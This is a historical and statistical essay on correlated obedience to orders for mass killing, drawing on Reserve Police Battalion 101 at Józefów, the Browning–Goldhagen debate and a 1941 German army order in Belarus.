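# Why soldiers and police obey together when ordered to commit mass killing

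## What correlated obedience means and how it can be measured

Correlated obedience is the tendency of people or units under the same order to obey or refuse together more often than they would if each decided independently. It matters most for the gravest orders. A ruler who wants civilians massacred needs many soldiers or police to do it, and people often hope that enough of them will refuse. Some extend this hope to human soldiers under a ruler who also has forces run by AI. The historical evidence comes from German units in the Second World War, Israeli border police in 1956, the Chinese army in 1989 and Rwanda in 1994, and psychologists have added experiments. The practical question is how much the possibility that each soldier or unit may refuse protects civilians.

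Part of the answer is how likely each person is to refuse. In June 2025 the Human Security Lab at the University of Massachusetts Amherst polled 818 active-duty US troops and reported the results in The Conversation's *4 in 5 US troops surveyed understand duty to disobey illegal orders* (2025). Between a third and a half said they were willing to disobey an order to shoot or starve civilians, torture prisoners or drop a nuclear bomb on a city. Respondents risk nothing by saying they would disobey, so real refusals are probably rarer. We would also need to know whether the refusals are independent of one another, which even an exact rate would not show.

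If ten units each have a 20% chance of refusing and decide independently, the chance that all ten obey is about 11% (0.8¹⁰), so the chance that at least one refuses is about 89%. If all ten always make the same decision, the chance that at least one refuses falls to 20%, the same as for a single unit. Deciding together also raises the chance that all ten refuse, from about one in ten million to one in five.

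So independence favours the victims only where a few refusals are enough to stop the killing:

| Refusals needed to stop the massacre | Chance if ten units decide independently | Chance if ten units decide alike |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 20% |
| 2 | 62% | 20% |
| 3 | 32% | 20% |
| 4 | 12% | 20% |
| 5 | 3% | 20% |
| 10 | about 1 in 10 million | 20% |

The row that applies depends on how easily the ruler can replace a unit that drops out, which he can sometimes do within days. *Those Who Said "No!"* (Kitterman 1988), a study of Germans who refused to execute civilians or prisoners, describes a police major, Bernhard Griese, who would not lend his battalion to the SD, the SS security service, for the execution of 365 Jews. While Griese travelled to his headquarters for written backing, the SD shot them itself.

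### Obedience rate and correlation

The obedience rate is the share of those under an order who carry it out. The rate can be high without correlation. If each of 300 men independently has a 95% chance of obeying, about 285 will obey. When obedience is correlated, the rate varies more between groups than it would if each man decided independently with the same average chance of obeying.

Suppose those 300 men form ten platoons of 30, and 60 of them refuse. If each man decided independently, each platoon would have about six refusers, give or take two or three. If instead everyone in two platoons refuses and everyone in the other eight obeys, the obedience rate is still 80%, but the correlation within platoons is as strong as it can be. A poll that questions troops individually, like the Amherst poll, can at best estimate the obedience rate, not the correlation.

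### Where correlation comes from

The most obvious source of correlated obedience is a shared order and setting. Members of a unit hear the same words from the same officer, after the same training and under the same threat of punishment. The economist Manski (2006) uses the term "correlated effects" for cases where people in a group behave alike because they face similar environments, rather than because they copy one another. In the Amherst poll, 69% of troops who were asked without any lead-in said they would obey an order to drop a nuclear bomb on a civilian city, compared with 56% of those who had first answered questions about the duty to disobey unlawful orders. Those earlier questions were a shared cue. An officer's briefing before an operation is another, and it can make a unit more or less likely to obey.

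Comrades also influence one another. Some of this is conformity, in which a man does what his comrades do to keep his place among them, which is different from deferring to a superior. Some of it is calculation, since a soldier may stay out of a mutiny he expects to fail and join one he expects to succeed. Each soldier then waits to see what the others will do, and an essay carried by Brewminate (2026) therefore describes such mutinies as coordination games. Refusal can also spread. According to The Conversation, the criminologist Eva Whitehead found in real cases that when some troops disobey, even indirectly, others more easily find the courage to do so.

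The third source is a commander who decides for everyone. His choice commits the unit before most of its members have had to make their own, so the whole unit's conduct depends on his conscience, or lack of one.

Telling these sources apart afterwards is hard, and for shared setting and comrades' influence there is a proof of how hard. Manski (1991), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, calls the difficulty the reflection problem, because the average behaviour of a group mirrors the behaviour of the people in it. A stripped-down version of his model goes as follows. The setting alone would bring a share *s* of a unit to obey. Each man's inclination to obey also rises by β times the share of the unit that obeys. The share *a* that ends up obeying must then satisfy

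a = s + βa, which gives a = s / (1 − β).

If 80% of a unit obeys, the setting may be strong and comrades may have no influence on one another (s = 0.8, β = 0), or the setting may be half as strong and comrades may have considerable influence (s = 0.4, β = 0.5). When all members of a group share one setting, no amount of data on who obeyed can distinguish between these explanations. Manski lists two other kinds of evidence: experiments that assign people to groups at random, and people's own accounts of why they acted as they did. Researchers studying massacres therefore have to rely heavily on testimony and laboratory work.

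### Putting a number on it

Statisticians measure how alike the members of a group are with the intraclass correlation, ρ (rho). Killip, Mahfoud and Pearce (2004), in *What Is an Intracluster Correlation Coefficient?*, define it as the variance between groups divided by the sum of the variance between and within groups. It ranges from 0, when members of a group are no more alike than people from different groups, to 1, when they all do the same. DeLong points out in *Intraclass Correlation* that when ρ is 1, one member is as informative as the whole group.

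From ρ follows the effective number of deciders: how many independent people would give as much protection against a uniform outcome as a larger group whose choices are correlated. For a group of n people it is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Killip and colleagues use this formula for medical trials, where the result is called the effective sample size. In their example, four doctors recruit 32 patients each, and a ρ of only 0.017 gives the 128 patients an effective sample size of 84.

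If each of 500 men has a 15% chance of refusing, an average of 75 refuse whatever the value of ρ, but the number varies more widely around 75 as ρ rises. Its variance is np(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of men and p is each man's chance of refusing. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) applies the same expression to majority votes among AI language models. With ρ = 0, the standard deviation is about 8, and the number of refusers will nearly always lie between 50 and 100. With ρ = 0.1, the standard deviation is about 57, and the share of men who refuse varies as much as it would among about 10 men deciding independently.

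These values are illustrative, not historical estimates. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most intraclass correlations between 0.00 and 0.20, with a very wide range, and Killip and colleagues give 0.01 to 0.02 as typical of human studies. Even at 0.02, the 500 men would count as only about 46 independent men. Both ranges come from health and education research, and men acting in sight of each other under one officer may well be more alike than patients who share a doctor.

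Adding men to a group barely raises the effective number of independent deciders, which approaches 1/ρ as n grows. At ρ = 0.1, a force of any size counts as at most 10. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) makes the same point about elections, where extra voters add little if they all vote in the same direction. Adding separate groups raises the effective number much more. Ten units of 50 men, with ρ = 0.1 inside each unit and no correlation between units, count as about 85 deciders, compared with 10 for the same 500 men in one block. The effective number therefore depends heavily on correlation between units as well as within them.

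ρ can be calculated from how often men copy their commander. In *Bridging Dependence*, Karge (2026) studies voters who each copy an opinion leader with probability π and otherwise follow their own judgement. He shows that ρ = π² if the leader is exactly as likely as the voters to choose a given option. In this model, a ρ of 0.1 means that each man copies his commander a little less than a third of the time. About 51 of the 500 men would then refuse if the commander obeys, and about 209 if he refuses.

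The effective number of deciders summarises the spread of refusals but is only a rough guide to the extremes, which matter most to the people under threat. In Karge's model, about 51 men refuse even when the commander obeys, so it is practically impossible that nobody refuses. If the men instead decided independently on nine occasions out of ten, and all 500 did the same thing on the tenth, the average number of refusals would still be 75 and ρ would still be 0.1, but there would be an 8.5% chance that nobody refused.

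### Kinds of refusal

Measuring refusal requires first defining it. *Breaking the Chain of Command* (Whitehead, 2021), a dissertation on the My Lai massacre of 1968 and the East German orders to fire on fleeing citizens, distinguishes direct from indirect disobedience. Soldiers disobey directly when they tell a superior they will not carry out the order, and indirectly when they avoid the act without saying so. In the Amherst poll, some troops said they would confront their superiors, while others thought of creating diversions, going absent without leave or falling violently ill.

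Of his 85 documented German cases, Kitterman lists 48 as outright refusals and only 8 as evasion. The evaders hid behind the trucks that had brought the victims, "lost" their weapons, shot wide on purpose or overlooked women and children in hiding. Evasion works best when nobody notices it, so the gap probably reflects what witnesses could later report more than how often men refused or evaded.

The other distinction is between personal and unit refusals. A personal refusal removes one person and leaves the rest of the unit to carry out the task, while a unit refusal, in which a commander refuses to let the unit take part, removes everyone at once. Most of Kitterman's refusers acted only for themselves, but in at least twelve cases an officer kept his unit out as well. Officers make up 57 of the 85 refusers, which Kitterman attributes to their better knowledge of military law and the chain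 of command.

The distinction is not always clear. In November 1941 Lieutenant Nikolaus Hornig was ordered to shoot 780 Soviet prisoners of war. He refused and explained his refusal to his men. None of them took part in the shooting, but the unit sealed off the outer edge of the site. Unit refusals make measurement difficult because everyone in the unit does the same thing, so an observer learns nothing about what the men would have done if the choice had been theirs.

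### What the evidence can show

From one unit on one day, researchers can learn its obedience rate and, if its members later talk, the pressures inside it, but not how far units act together. Even the correlation within the unit is hard to infer from one day's count. If 12 of 500 men refuse, the men may have decided separately, each with a small chance of refusing. Or each man's usual chance of refusing may have been 15%, but some shared cause led nearly all of them to obey that day.

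Measuring correlation between units requires several units that received the same order, and preferably more than one such order. If every unit obeys on one occasion, the result is consistent with either correlation or a high obedience rate. If some units obey and others refuse, the cause is something that differed between them, often the commander. Records of this kind are scarce, but the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Ordinary Soldiers* presents one, an order given in October 1941 to three company commanders of the same German battalion. Such detail is unusual for units this small, and it exists because a German court investigated and tried two of the men for murder relatively soon after the war.

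This dependence on courts is part of a wider selection problem. Massacres lead to trials and books, but orders that were never carried out often do not. In the earlier example of ten units that decide alike, with a 20% chance of refusing, all ten refuse one order in five. If those refusals go unrecorded, historians will find only cases in which all ten units obeyed, and they may conclude that soldiers never refuse such orders. The opposite bias is also possible, since a case in which neighbouring units responded differently to the same order is more instructive than another uniform massacre, and historians are therefore more likely to study it.

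The number of known refusals also depends on who has searched for them. Kitterman's 85 cases include at least 24 that Herbert Jäger's earlier German study did not have. Kitterman had found 135 by the time of a later conference talk, reported in Deseret News' *Not all died for trying to protect Jews*, and nobody in those cases died for refusing. Many of the details come from postwar prosecutors' files, and some come from the refusers themselves, who had strong reasons to present their conduct well. A main source for Griese's story, for example, is his own 1959 testimony. Kitterman calls the documentation inadequate in many cases. His lists also don't include the number of men who received such orders, and without it nobody can calculate an obedience rate from the 85 or 135 refusals.

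## Reserve Police Battalion 101 at Józefów, 1942

Reserve Police Battalion 101 was a German police unit of nearly 500 men that took part in the murder of Jews in occupied Poland in 1942 and 1943. It carried out its first massacre on 13 July 1942 in the village of Józefów, where its commander offered beforehand to excuse men who did not feel up to the task. Only about a dozen accepted. The case is useful for studying correlated obedience because the men had a choice and many of them later described what they and their comrades did.

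In *Ordinary Men* (1992), the historian Christopher Browning reconstructed the events from the files of Hamburg prosecutors, who interrogated 210 former members of the battalion in the 1960s and early 1970s. He estimates that in sixteen months the battalion took part in shooting at least 38,000 Jews and deporting another 45,000 to the gas chambers of Treblinka. Files like these are rare. Browning explained in an interview (Psychiatry Podcast, *Ordinary Men Transcript*) that in most trials of killing units, the prosecutors had no list of members and could question only the officers, who lied for one another. This battalion's roster survived, so the prosecutors could also find the ordinary policemen.

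### The men and their officers

The battalion belonged to the Order Police, the uniformed branch of the German police. Its rank and file were reservists whom the army considered too old for the front. Browning's *One Day in Jozefow* gives their average age as 39. Most came from Hamburg. Over 60% were working-class, with dockers and lorry drivers the largest groups, and most of the rest were clerks and salesmen. They had grown up before the Nazis took power in 1933 and so had known moral standards other than those of the Nazis.

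About a quarter of the battalion's men belonged to the Nazi Party, a high share for their class. The final chapter of *Ordinary Men*, reprinted in The Montréal Review in 2024, suggests that the police may have preferred party members when drafting reservists, though no document proves it. Even so, nobody had picked these men for killing. The SS used the battalion because only units of this kind were available behind the lines.

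Major Wilhelm Trapp, the commander, was a 53-year-old career policeman whom his men called "Papa Trapp". He had joined the Nazi Party in 1932, but the SS had never admitted him. His two captains, Julius Wohlauf and Wolfgang Hoffmann, were SS officers in their late twenties who thought him weak and unmilitary. At Józefów, a man's chance of being excused depended partly on which superior he asked.

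### Trapp's offer

Around 11 July, Trapp received orders to round up the roughly 1,800 Jews of Józefów. The battalion was to send the men of working age to a labour camp in Lublin and shoot everyone else.

Lieutenant Heinz Buchmann, a reserve officer who ran a family timber business in Hamburg, heard about the plan on the evening of 12 July. He told Trapp's adjutant that he would in no case take part in shooting defenceless women and children, and asked for another assignment. The adjutant put him in charge of escorting the workers to Lublin. According to *Ordinary Men*, Buchmann's captain, Wohlauf, learned of the new assignment but not the reason for it. Buchmann had refused openly, but so few people knew of it that his example could hardly have encouraged anyone else that night. He also refused only on his own behalf, and First Company, in which he commanded a platoon, supplied the first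 firing squads without him.

The men learned what they had to do only the next morning. They left their quarters at about two o'clock, reached the village at dawn and gathered in a half-circle around Trapp. In tears, he told them that the orders came from above, that he disliked them, and that it might help to remember the bombs falling on women and children in Germany. Then he said that any of the older men who did not feel up to the task could step out.

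After a few moments one man, whom Browning calls Otto-Julius Schimke, stepped forward. Hoffmann, his company commander, was furious that one of his own men had broken ranks first and began to berate him. Trapp told Hoffmann to be quiet and took Schimke under his protection. Another ten or twelve men then stepped out, handed in their rifles and waited for other duties.

These men probably did not decide independently. None of them moved until they had seen one man refuse and Major Trapp defend him. A few may have needed longer to make up their minds, but the others now had evidence that the offer was genuine and that Trapp would overrule a hostile captain. If Trapp had let Captain Hoffmann go on, fewer would probably have followed.

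The dozen who stepped out are a poor measure of how many men were unwilling. Trapp had made his offer only to the older men, everyone had to decide within moments in front of the whole battalion, and many had not yet grasped that they might have to do the shooting themselves. Most of the policemen interrogated after the war denied having had a choice. When prosecutors confronted them with other men's testimony, many said that they had not heard the offer or could not remember it. Some may have been telling the truth, but admitting that they had heard it would have meant giving up the defence that they had no choice.

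### Later requests and evasion

Trapp sent most of Third Company to surround the village. The other men searched the houses and drove the Jews to the marketplace. First Company then went to a nearby forest to form the firing squads, while Second Company loaded the victims onto trucks.

Once the men of First Company knew what their task was, several asked for a different one. Their first sergeant, Kammer, gave guard duty to those who came to him, some of whom knew him well. Two men went to Captain Wohlauf instead and pleaded that they were fathers. He told them they could lie down beside the victims. At midday Kammer also released these two and some older men, and Trapp let them return to barracks.

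By mid-morning the officers could see that the shooting would not be over by nightfall. Trapp brought in Third Company to guard the marketplace and sent the men of Second Company to the forest as additional shooters. One of their sergeants, Steinmetz, had warned them the day before that he did not want to see any cowards. When he again offered to excuse anyone who did not feel up to shooting, nobody came forward.

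This silence could have occurred without conformity. About 2.5% of the battalion had stepped out at dawn. If each man in a platoon of 30 independently had a 2.5% chance of doing so, nobody would step out in almost half of such platoons (0.975³⁰ ≈ 0.47).

Stronger evidence of correlation comes from later in the day. In one squad of five to eight men, every man asked to stop after shooting ten to twenty people. Even if each man had a 20% chance of dropping out, five men deciding independently would all do so only about once in 3,000 times. One of them said that he could no longer bear to watch what the man next to him was doing. The men may have talked each other into stopping, or they may have reacted separately to the same experience. The difficulty of telling these explanations apart is an example of Manski's reflection problem.

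News of exemptions also spread among the men, which makes their refusals less independent of one another. Sergeant Hergert, who helped lead another group, insisted that nobody in it could withdraw beforehand. Once the shooting had begun, he and his lieutenant gave other duties to men who said they could not shoot women and children. One policeman in the group recalled that word went round that anyone who could not take it any longer could report.

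Other men avoided the shooting without asking anybody. Some hid in the priest's garden during the round-up until they feared that someone would notice. Others searched houses as slowly as they could, so that they would not be at the marketplace when the sergeants picked firing squads. In the forest, where small groups came and went all day, a few stayed by the trucks and tried to look busy. One remembered his comrades calling him a "weakling", but he suffered no other consequences. Another man deliberately missed his fourth victim, ran into the woods and sat there for two or three hours without anyone noticing his absence.

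Two policemen described some collective disobedience during the round-up. The orders were to shoot infants on the spot, along with people too frail to walk, but the two testified that almost all the men tacitly avoided shooting infants and let mothers carry them to the marketplace. Other witnesses disagreed and remembered dead infants in the houses and streets. If the policemen's account is right, men who could not bring themselves to defy an order openly were able to ignore part of it together, without anybody proposing it. This saved none of the children, because the battalion took the people in the marketplace to the forest and shot them.

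The shooting ended at about nine in the evening, some seventeen hours after the battalion had arrived. About 1,500 people were dead.

### How many men did not shoot

*Ordinary Men* estimates that perhaps 10 to 20% of the men assigned to the firing squads at Józefów either evaded the shooting or asked for release after it had begun. This estimate is best known as the share of the men who did not kill, but it leaves out the many policemen who had other duties that day, and nobody can say how they would have behaved in the forest. It also includes men who killed before they stopped, such as the squad whose members had already shot ten to twenty people each, so the share of the assigned men who killed nobody must have been smaller than the share who dropped out.

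Browning is less careful about this in his final chapter, where he writes that 80 to 90% of the battalion's men went on to kill. For Józefów, that treats the men on guard duty as if they had behaved like the men in the firing squads.

The estimate is based largely on two pieces of testimony. Hergert admitted excusing as many as five men from a group of forty or fifty, which is 10 to 12.5%. In the part of Second Company from which prosecutors interrogated the most shooters, Browning could identify six men who quit within the first four rounds, in addition to the squad that left later. He says nobody can establish the number with any certainty.

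The true share could plausibly be somewhat below 10% or above 20%. The witnesses spoke some twenty years later and many were potential defendants, so a man who had shot all day had good reason to say he had soon stopped. But prosecutors questioned fewer than half of the battalion's members, and some evasion will have gone unnoticed. Much of the evidence also comes from a single platoon.

Still, the difference between the dozen who stepped out at dawn and the larger number who dropped out later is too big to come from faulty memories alone. The horror of the killing explains part of it. Most of those who quit spoke of physical revulsion, which they could not have felt so strongly before they began. Refusing was also less public in the forest, where a man could speak quietly to a sergeant he knew or wander off instead of stepping out in front of 500 others.

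### Browning's explanation: conformity

Browning starts from the fact that the battalion was ordered to kill the Jews of Józefów but no individual man was. This rules out the usual defence that disobedience meant death. Because the battalion was going to kill these people anyway, a man who refused saved nobody and left his share of a hateful job to his comrades.

The other policemen could shun a man who refused to take part. At home in Hamburg he would still have had his family and friends, but in Poland the policemen lived among people who regarded them as enemies, and he would have had almost nobody outside the battalion to turn to.

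Stepping out could also look like a reproach, as if the refuser thought himself too good for what the others were doing. According to Browning, most of the men who did not shoot tried to avoid this impression by pleading that they were "too weak". The excuse protected them, but in using it they accepted that a tough man would be able to shoot women and children. They also gave their comrades no reason to stop, because they were talking only about themselves, whereas saying that the killing was wrong would have challenged everyone who heard it.

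In a speech to SS leaders in October 1943, Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS and police, praised obedience but accepted this excuse, saying that a man whose nerves were finished could leave and take his pension.

Some of the testimony supports the argument. One policeman asked who would have "dared" to lose face before the assembled troops. Another said that no one wants to be thought a coward, and that it was one thing to refuse at the start and another to try and then be unable to go on. These statements are more credible than most of what the men said in their defence, because obeying an order is a better excuse than fearing comrades' opinions. The psychologist Stanley Milgram, whose experimental volunteers gave what they believed were electric shocks, likewise found that people prefer to attribute their conduct to authority. Browning infers that conformity mattered even more than the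 policemen admitted.

Some of the evidence fits less well with comradeship as an explanation. The battalion had only recently reached full strength, and many of the men did not yet know each other, so comradeship can't have been at its strongest. One man who shot as many as twenty people before he quit explained that without him the Jews "were not going to escape their fate anyway". He could reason this way without any pressure from his comrades, as long as he expected them to obey. When every man reasons this way, each one's obedience gives the others a reason to obey, even if none of them cares what his comrades think of him.

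Authority was also more complicated than the contrast with conformity suggests. Trapp was a weak commander who wept over his orders, but he invoked powerful superiors, and his men were fond of him. Some may have stayed in the ranks because they did not want to abandon him. Browning concedes that the case differs from any experiment in too many ways to support firm conclusions about which motive counted most.

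The two men who explained their refusals in most detail gave practical reasons as well as moral ones. Buchmann said that he had a prosperous business at home and did not need promotion, unlike the young captains, who "wanted to become something". The other, a skilled craftsman with his own firm, said much the same. A few others mentioned their politics, including a former Communist and a former Social Democrat. These men all had a livelihood or a conviction outside the police that made the battalion's opinion of them matter less. But most of the reservists had civilian jobs to go back to, and the majority of them still took part in the shooting.

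### How the battalion went on killing

The massacre at Józefów continued despite the refusals because other men could do the refusers' share. If 150 men had to shoot 1,500 people, each would have to shoot ten. If 30 of the men dropped out, the other 120 would have to shoot twelve or thirteen each, and the killing might take longer. When the shooting at Józefów went too slowly, Trapp sent more men and Hergert proposed a faster procedure.

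The officers also put most of the men they excused to work guarding the road, going with the trucks or standing watch at the marketplace, all of which the massacre required. Buchmann himself escorted the workers whom the battalion had separated from their families. A man who refuses to shoot but guards the victims frees another man to shoot them, so his refusal may not reduce the number of shooters.

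Demoralisation was a bigger problem for Trapp than refusal. Nearly all the men came back bitter and shaken, including those who had shot all day. The remedy was to divide the labour differently. In most later operations the battalion cleared ghettos and forced people onto trains to Treblinka, where others killed them out of the policemen's sight. The battalion usually worked alongside auxiliaries whom the SS had recruited from Soviet prisoners of war and trained at the Trawniki camp, and it left the most brutal tasks to them. The SS brought in specialists for the largest shootings. The policemen later talked about the deportations with detachment, often saying that they had only been "in the police cordon".

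The battalion continued to shoot people itself, at Serokomla, Talcyn and Kock and in countless searches for Jews in hiding, which the men called "Jew hunts". It developed what Browning calls unwritten ground rules for these shootings. For small ones, the officers asked for volunteers or chose men they knew to be willing. For large ones, they did not compel anyone who would not kill. If an officer tried to force a man, the man could refuse, because everyone knew that Trapp would not back the officer. However, all but the most open critics still had to take part in cordons and round-ups.

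These rules made further refusals almost irrelevant. Browning told the Psychiatry Podcast that the number of men who avoided shooting grew over time, while others became used to it and some came to enjoy it. Trapp's officers needed only enough willing men for each firing squad, not the whole battalion, and after Józefów they knew who those men were. Nearly everyone they picked would shoot, even as the share of the battalion willing to shoot fell.

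Refusers faced consequences, though for most these were minor. Schimke was sent on almost every operation against partisans but was left out of the "Jew hunts". Another man got extra guard duty and no promotion because his officers considered him "no man". Officers usually tolerated men who did not shoot, but one vengeful officer put a man on a firing squad because he had not yet shot anyone.

Buchmann told Trapp that he would take no part in actions against Jews without a direct personal order. Trapp protected him, and headquarters passed orders for these actions to Buchmann's deputy until Buchmann was transferred to Hamburg in November 1942. But he gave way at least once. Shortly before he left, when Trapp was absent and the local Security Police were giving the orders, he led his men to a shooting site at Łuków. His earlier refusals had depended partly on Trapp's acceptance of them.

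Browning says in the interview that German authorities could tolerate individual abstention but would arrest and try a man who recruited comrades to join him. The rule seems well designed to keep men from refusing together, and a battalion with men to spare could absorb individual refusals.

Only Trapp could have kept the whole battalion out of the killing. A few days after Józefów, he entered the village of Alekzandrów with parts of two companies, and they rounded up a small number of Jews. After some hesitation, he let them go home. *Ordinary Men* suggests that he probably expected Trawniki men to do the shooting, and they did not arrive. Whatever his motive, his decision spared the Jews they had rounded up that day, while dozens of individual refusals at Józefów had not prevented the massacre.

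### Goldhagen's explanation: shared belief

The political scientist Daniel Goldhagen studied the same battalion in *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996) and rejected Browning's explanation. He argues that the killers were moved by antisemitic beliefs that had been widespread in Germany for decades. In his view, they thought killing Jews was right, so they needed little pressure from comrades or superiors. He believes millions of other Germans would have done the same in their position.

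Goldhagen begins his evidence with Hoffmann, the captain who had berated Schimke. In January 1943 Hoffmann was ordered to have his men sign a declaration that they would not steal, plunder or take goods without paying. He refused in writing because he found the suggestion insulting to decent German soldiers. Goldhagen concludes that these men were capable of disobeying orders they thought wrong. He argues that when they obeyed orders to kill Jews, it was because they did not think the killing was wrong.

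He also objects to explaining the killings with everyday psychology. The taboo against killing defenceless people, especially children, is very strong. In his view, a wish to fit in may explain minor misdeeds, but not why men shot children at close range, or why many did so with zeal and cruelty. When men do give way to comrades, he says, they do so because they value their comrades' approval more than the victims' lives, so their values are still part of the explanation.

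In the afterword to a later edition of *Ordinary Men*, Browning accepts part of this argument. He agrees that most ordinary Germans who had to kill Jews in eastern Europe became willing killers, and that years of propaganda had affected them. *Ordinary Men* itself describes the victims as outside the policemen's "circle of human obligation". The disagreement is over whether antisemitism was enough by itself and whether most Germans shared a murderous form of it before 1933. Browning points out that the Nazis never won more than 37% of the vote in a free election and that many of their voters had other reasons for supporting them.

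He also argues that Germans killed groups other than Jews on an enormous scale. About two million Soviet prisoners of war died in German hands in the first nine months of the war with the Soviet Union. The battalion itself shot Poles at Niezdów, a massacre that hatred of Jews can't explain. The men went there to carry out a reprisal after hearing that someone had killed a German policeman, and they found mostly elderly women. Although word came that the policeman was only wounded, they shot the villagers and then went to the cinema.

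The third dispute is about testimony. Goldhagen disregards any statement a man made to excuse himself, including a denial that he inwardly agreed with the killing, unless another source confirms it. Browning replies that almost nothing could confirm what a man felt in 1942, so the rule leaves only the evidence that favors Goldhagen's theory. He adds that Goldhagen applies the rule unevenly, taking the men's distress seriously when they had shot Poles at Talcyn but not when they had shot Jews at Józefów. These are good objections to the method, but they do not show that the policemen's accounts of their own reluctance are true. The interrogators hardly asked about antisemitism, and men facing prosecution had no reason to bring it up.

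The men's behaviour when nobody was watching would be a better test of why they killed. Those who killed to keep their comrades' respect should have stopped when their comrades couldn't see them, but those who killed from conviction should not have. Many of the policemen said that on patrols they had let people go when no "go-getter" was there to report them. If they were telling the truth, this strongly supports Browning's emphasis on peer pressure. But a guilty man would make the same claim, and most of the people who could have confirmed it were dead.

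If Goldhagen is right, the men behaved alike because they had brought the same beliefs with them from Germany. Splitting up the battalion or letting each man decide in private would have made little difference. Another German unit would probably have done the same, though a force with other beliefs might have refused. If Browning is right, much of the similarity in their behavior arose inside the unit. More men would then have refused if each had decided in private, and perhaps also if a few respected men had stepped out early. But the same pressures exist in any close-knit unit in any country. The Wilson Quarterly's *Why Did 'Ordinary' Germans Kill Jews?* reports that the writer Adam Shatz considers Browning's account more pessimistic about human nature for this reason.

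### Kühl's explanation: membership

The German sociologist Stefan Kühl, in *Ordinary Organizations* (2016), thinks that both sides look too hard for a typical motive. He argues that the battalion, like other organisations, did not need its members to share one. Some policemen believed in the killing, while others served because they had been drafted, needed the pay or did not want to let their comrades down. As members, they were all generally ready to do whatever the organisation treated as part of the job. Once the state had defined killing Jews as police work, men with different motives could carry it out together.

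The battalion's rules fit this account fairly well. Shooting became optional, and a growing number of men declined to do it. Cordons and round-ups remained compulsory, and almost everyone took part in them, including men who would not shoot. But shooting was also more horrifying than the other duties, so the difference can't be attributed to the rules alone.

On Kühl's view, policemen tend to obey together well beyond a single unit, because every battalion in the same police force has much the same rules of membership. Differences in the men's motives do little to protect victims when all those motives lead to the same conduct. But the rules can change, and if a superior declares that an order falls outside a policeman's duty, many men may change their behaviour at once, even if their beliefs stay the same.

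### Other battalions and the Luxembourgers

Other police battalions allow a rough comparison. Those that followed the SS killing squads into the Soviet Union in 1941 had more preparation than Battalion 101. Their officers told them about the orders to execute captured Communists, and some commanders gave speeches to inspire them. In October 1941, Reserve Police Battalion 133 took part in a massacre of at least 10,000 Jews at Stanisławów. Browning knows of no other commander who invited his men to stay out of a killing as openly as Trapp did. Battalions killed whether or not their officers had prepared them in this way, and Battalion 101 did so even though Trapp had offered to excuse his men.

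Edward Westermann, in *Hitler's Police Battalions* (2005), attributes this similarity to a military and racist culture that the police leadership had built across the whole force over years. He thus emphasizes causes that all the battalions shared over what happened among the men of a single unit. Browning is more doubtful about the effect of indoctrination, at least on Battalion 101. The surviving teaching materials contain plenty of racism, but nothing that prepared policemen to shoot unarmed Jewish women and children, and the most thorough pamphlet appeared in 1943, after most of the victims in the battalion's area were dead.

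A comparison of battalions that killed also leaves out those that did not. Major Griese served in the same police force as Trapp but refused to lend his battalion to the SD, so whatever the battalions had in common did not force every commander to make the same decision.

Battalion 101 included fourteen men from Luxembourg, whose presence is the closest thing to an experiment on the role of belief. They had the same officers and orders as the Germans but had grown up in a different country. If Goldhagen is right that a specifically German antisemitism drove the killing, they should have behaved differently. Browning argues that they seem to have acted much like their German comrades, which would point to the situation rather than upbringing as the cause. He calls the evidence suggestive rather than conclusive, and Goldhagen answers that fourteen men are too few to support a general conclusion.

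The Luxembourgers in First Company went with Buchmann to escort the workers to the train and were not in the firing squads, so their conduct at Józefów doesn't show whether they would have shot. Even if all fourteen had killed as readily as the Germans in later operations, they might have done so because the situation affected both groups in the same way, or because, as a small minority of foreigners, they were copying the majority.

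## One order to three German army companies, Belarus 1941

In early October 1941, Major Alfred Commichau ordered his three company commanders to kill all the Jews in the areas where their companies were stationed. One commander obeyed at once, one refused on behalf of his company, and one stalled for a few days and then gave in. The three companies belonged to the same battalion and received the same order at about the same time, so the case is unusually close to a natural experiment on the effect of a commander.

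Much of the evidence comes from a West German trial in the 1950s. The historian Waitman Beorn used the trial's files and wartime army records in *A Calculus of Complicity* (2011), and later helped write the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's case study of the battalion.

### The battalion and its orders

The 1st Battalion of the 691st Infantry Regiment was an ordinary army unit. Its division had spent the summer occupying the Loire Valley in France and took over security duties in Belarus, about 150 kilometres behind the front, only on 19 September 1941. The battalion was supposed to protect supply routes from partisans, irregular fighters behind German lines, but casualty figures suggest that there were still few of them. Partisans had raided the battalion's headquarters in late September and killed two soldiers, but the unit was still on the march at the time.

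The army had already made it easier to kill civilians. In May 1941 the high command suspended most courts-martial for crimes against civilians in the east and called for ruthless action against guerrillas, saboteurs and Jews. On 24 September General Max von Schenckendorff, who commanded the rear area, opened a three-day conference on partisan warfare in Mogilev. Arthur Nebe, the head of an SS killing unit, spoke there about the "Jewish Question" in connection with the partisans. The next day the participants watched a village search. The searchers found no partisans but shot 13 Jewish men and 19 Jewish women.

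Commichau's adjutant attended the conference, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *691st Regiment in October 1941*, and Commichau gave his order about two weeks later. Schenckendorff's staff also sent a report on the conference to every company in the rear area. Such training tends to make units act alike even when they are far apart and never see one another.

### Three commanders

First Lieutenant Hermann Kuhls, aged 33, commanded Second Company. He had joined the Nazi Party in 1929 and belonged to the SS. His soldiers considered him radical and openly antisemitic. He began the shootings immediately. The museum's case study does not include the number of people his company killed.

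First Lieutenant Josef Sibille of First Company was 47, a veteran of the First World War, a Nazi Party member and the local leader of a Nazi teachers' group. He later described his refusal in a letter to a prosecutor, which the US Holocaust Memorial Museum quotes. Commichau telephoned to say there would be no peace from the partisans until the Jews were gone. Sibille had "anxious hours and a sleepless night", while Commichau kept calling. He then told Commichau his company would not shoot any Jews unless it caught them with partisans, because he could not expect decent German soldiers to dirty their hands with such things. Commichau asked when he would "be hard for once". "In this case, never," Sibille answered. Commichau gave him three days to carry out the order, and Sibille said he never would.

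In this account Sibille talks about the honour of his soldiers and hardly mentions the victims. Captain Hoffmann of Battalion 101 also appealed to the decency of German soldiers, but he did so to avoid signing a promise not to steal. Sibille's family believed that he also had moral and religious objections, but he may have thought these were less likely to persuade a major.

Captain Friedrich Nöll, who commanded Third Company, was almost 44. Like Sibille, he was a teacher and had fought in the First World War, and he had spent four years in the SA, the Nazi stormtroopers. Some of his men thought him strict, while others called him weak and indecisive. He resembled Sibille much more than Kuhls in age, profession and party record, so a ruler who chose officers by these criteria could not have predicted whether Nöll or Sibille would refuse.

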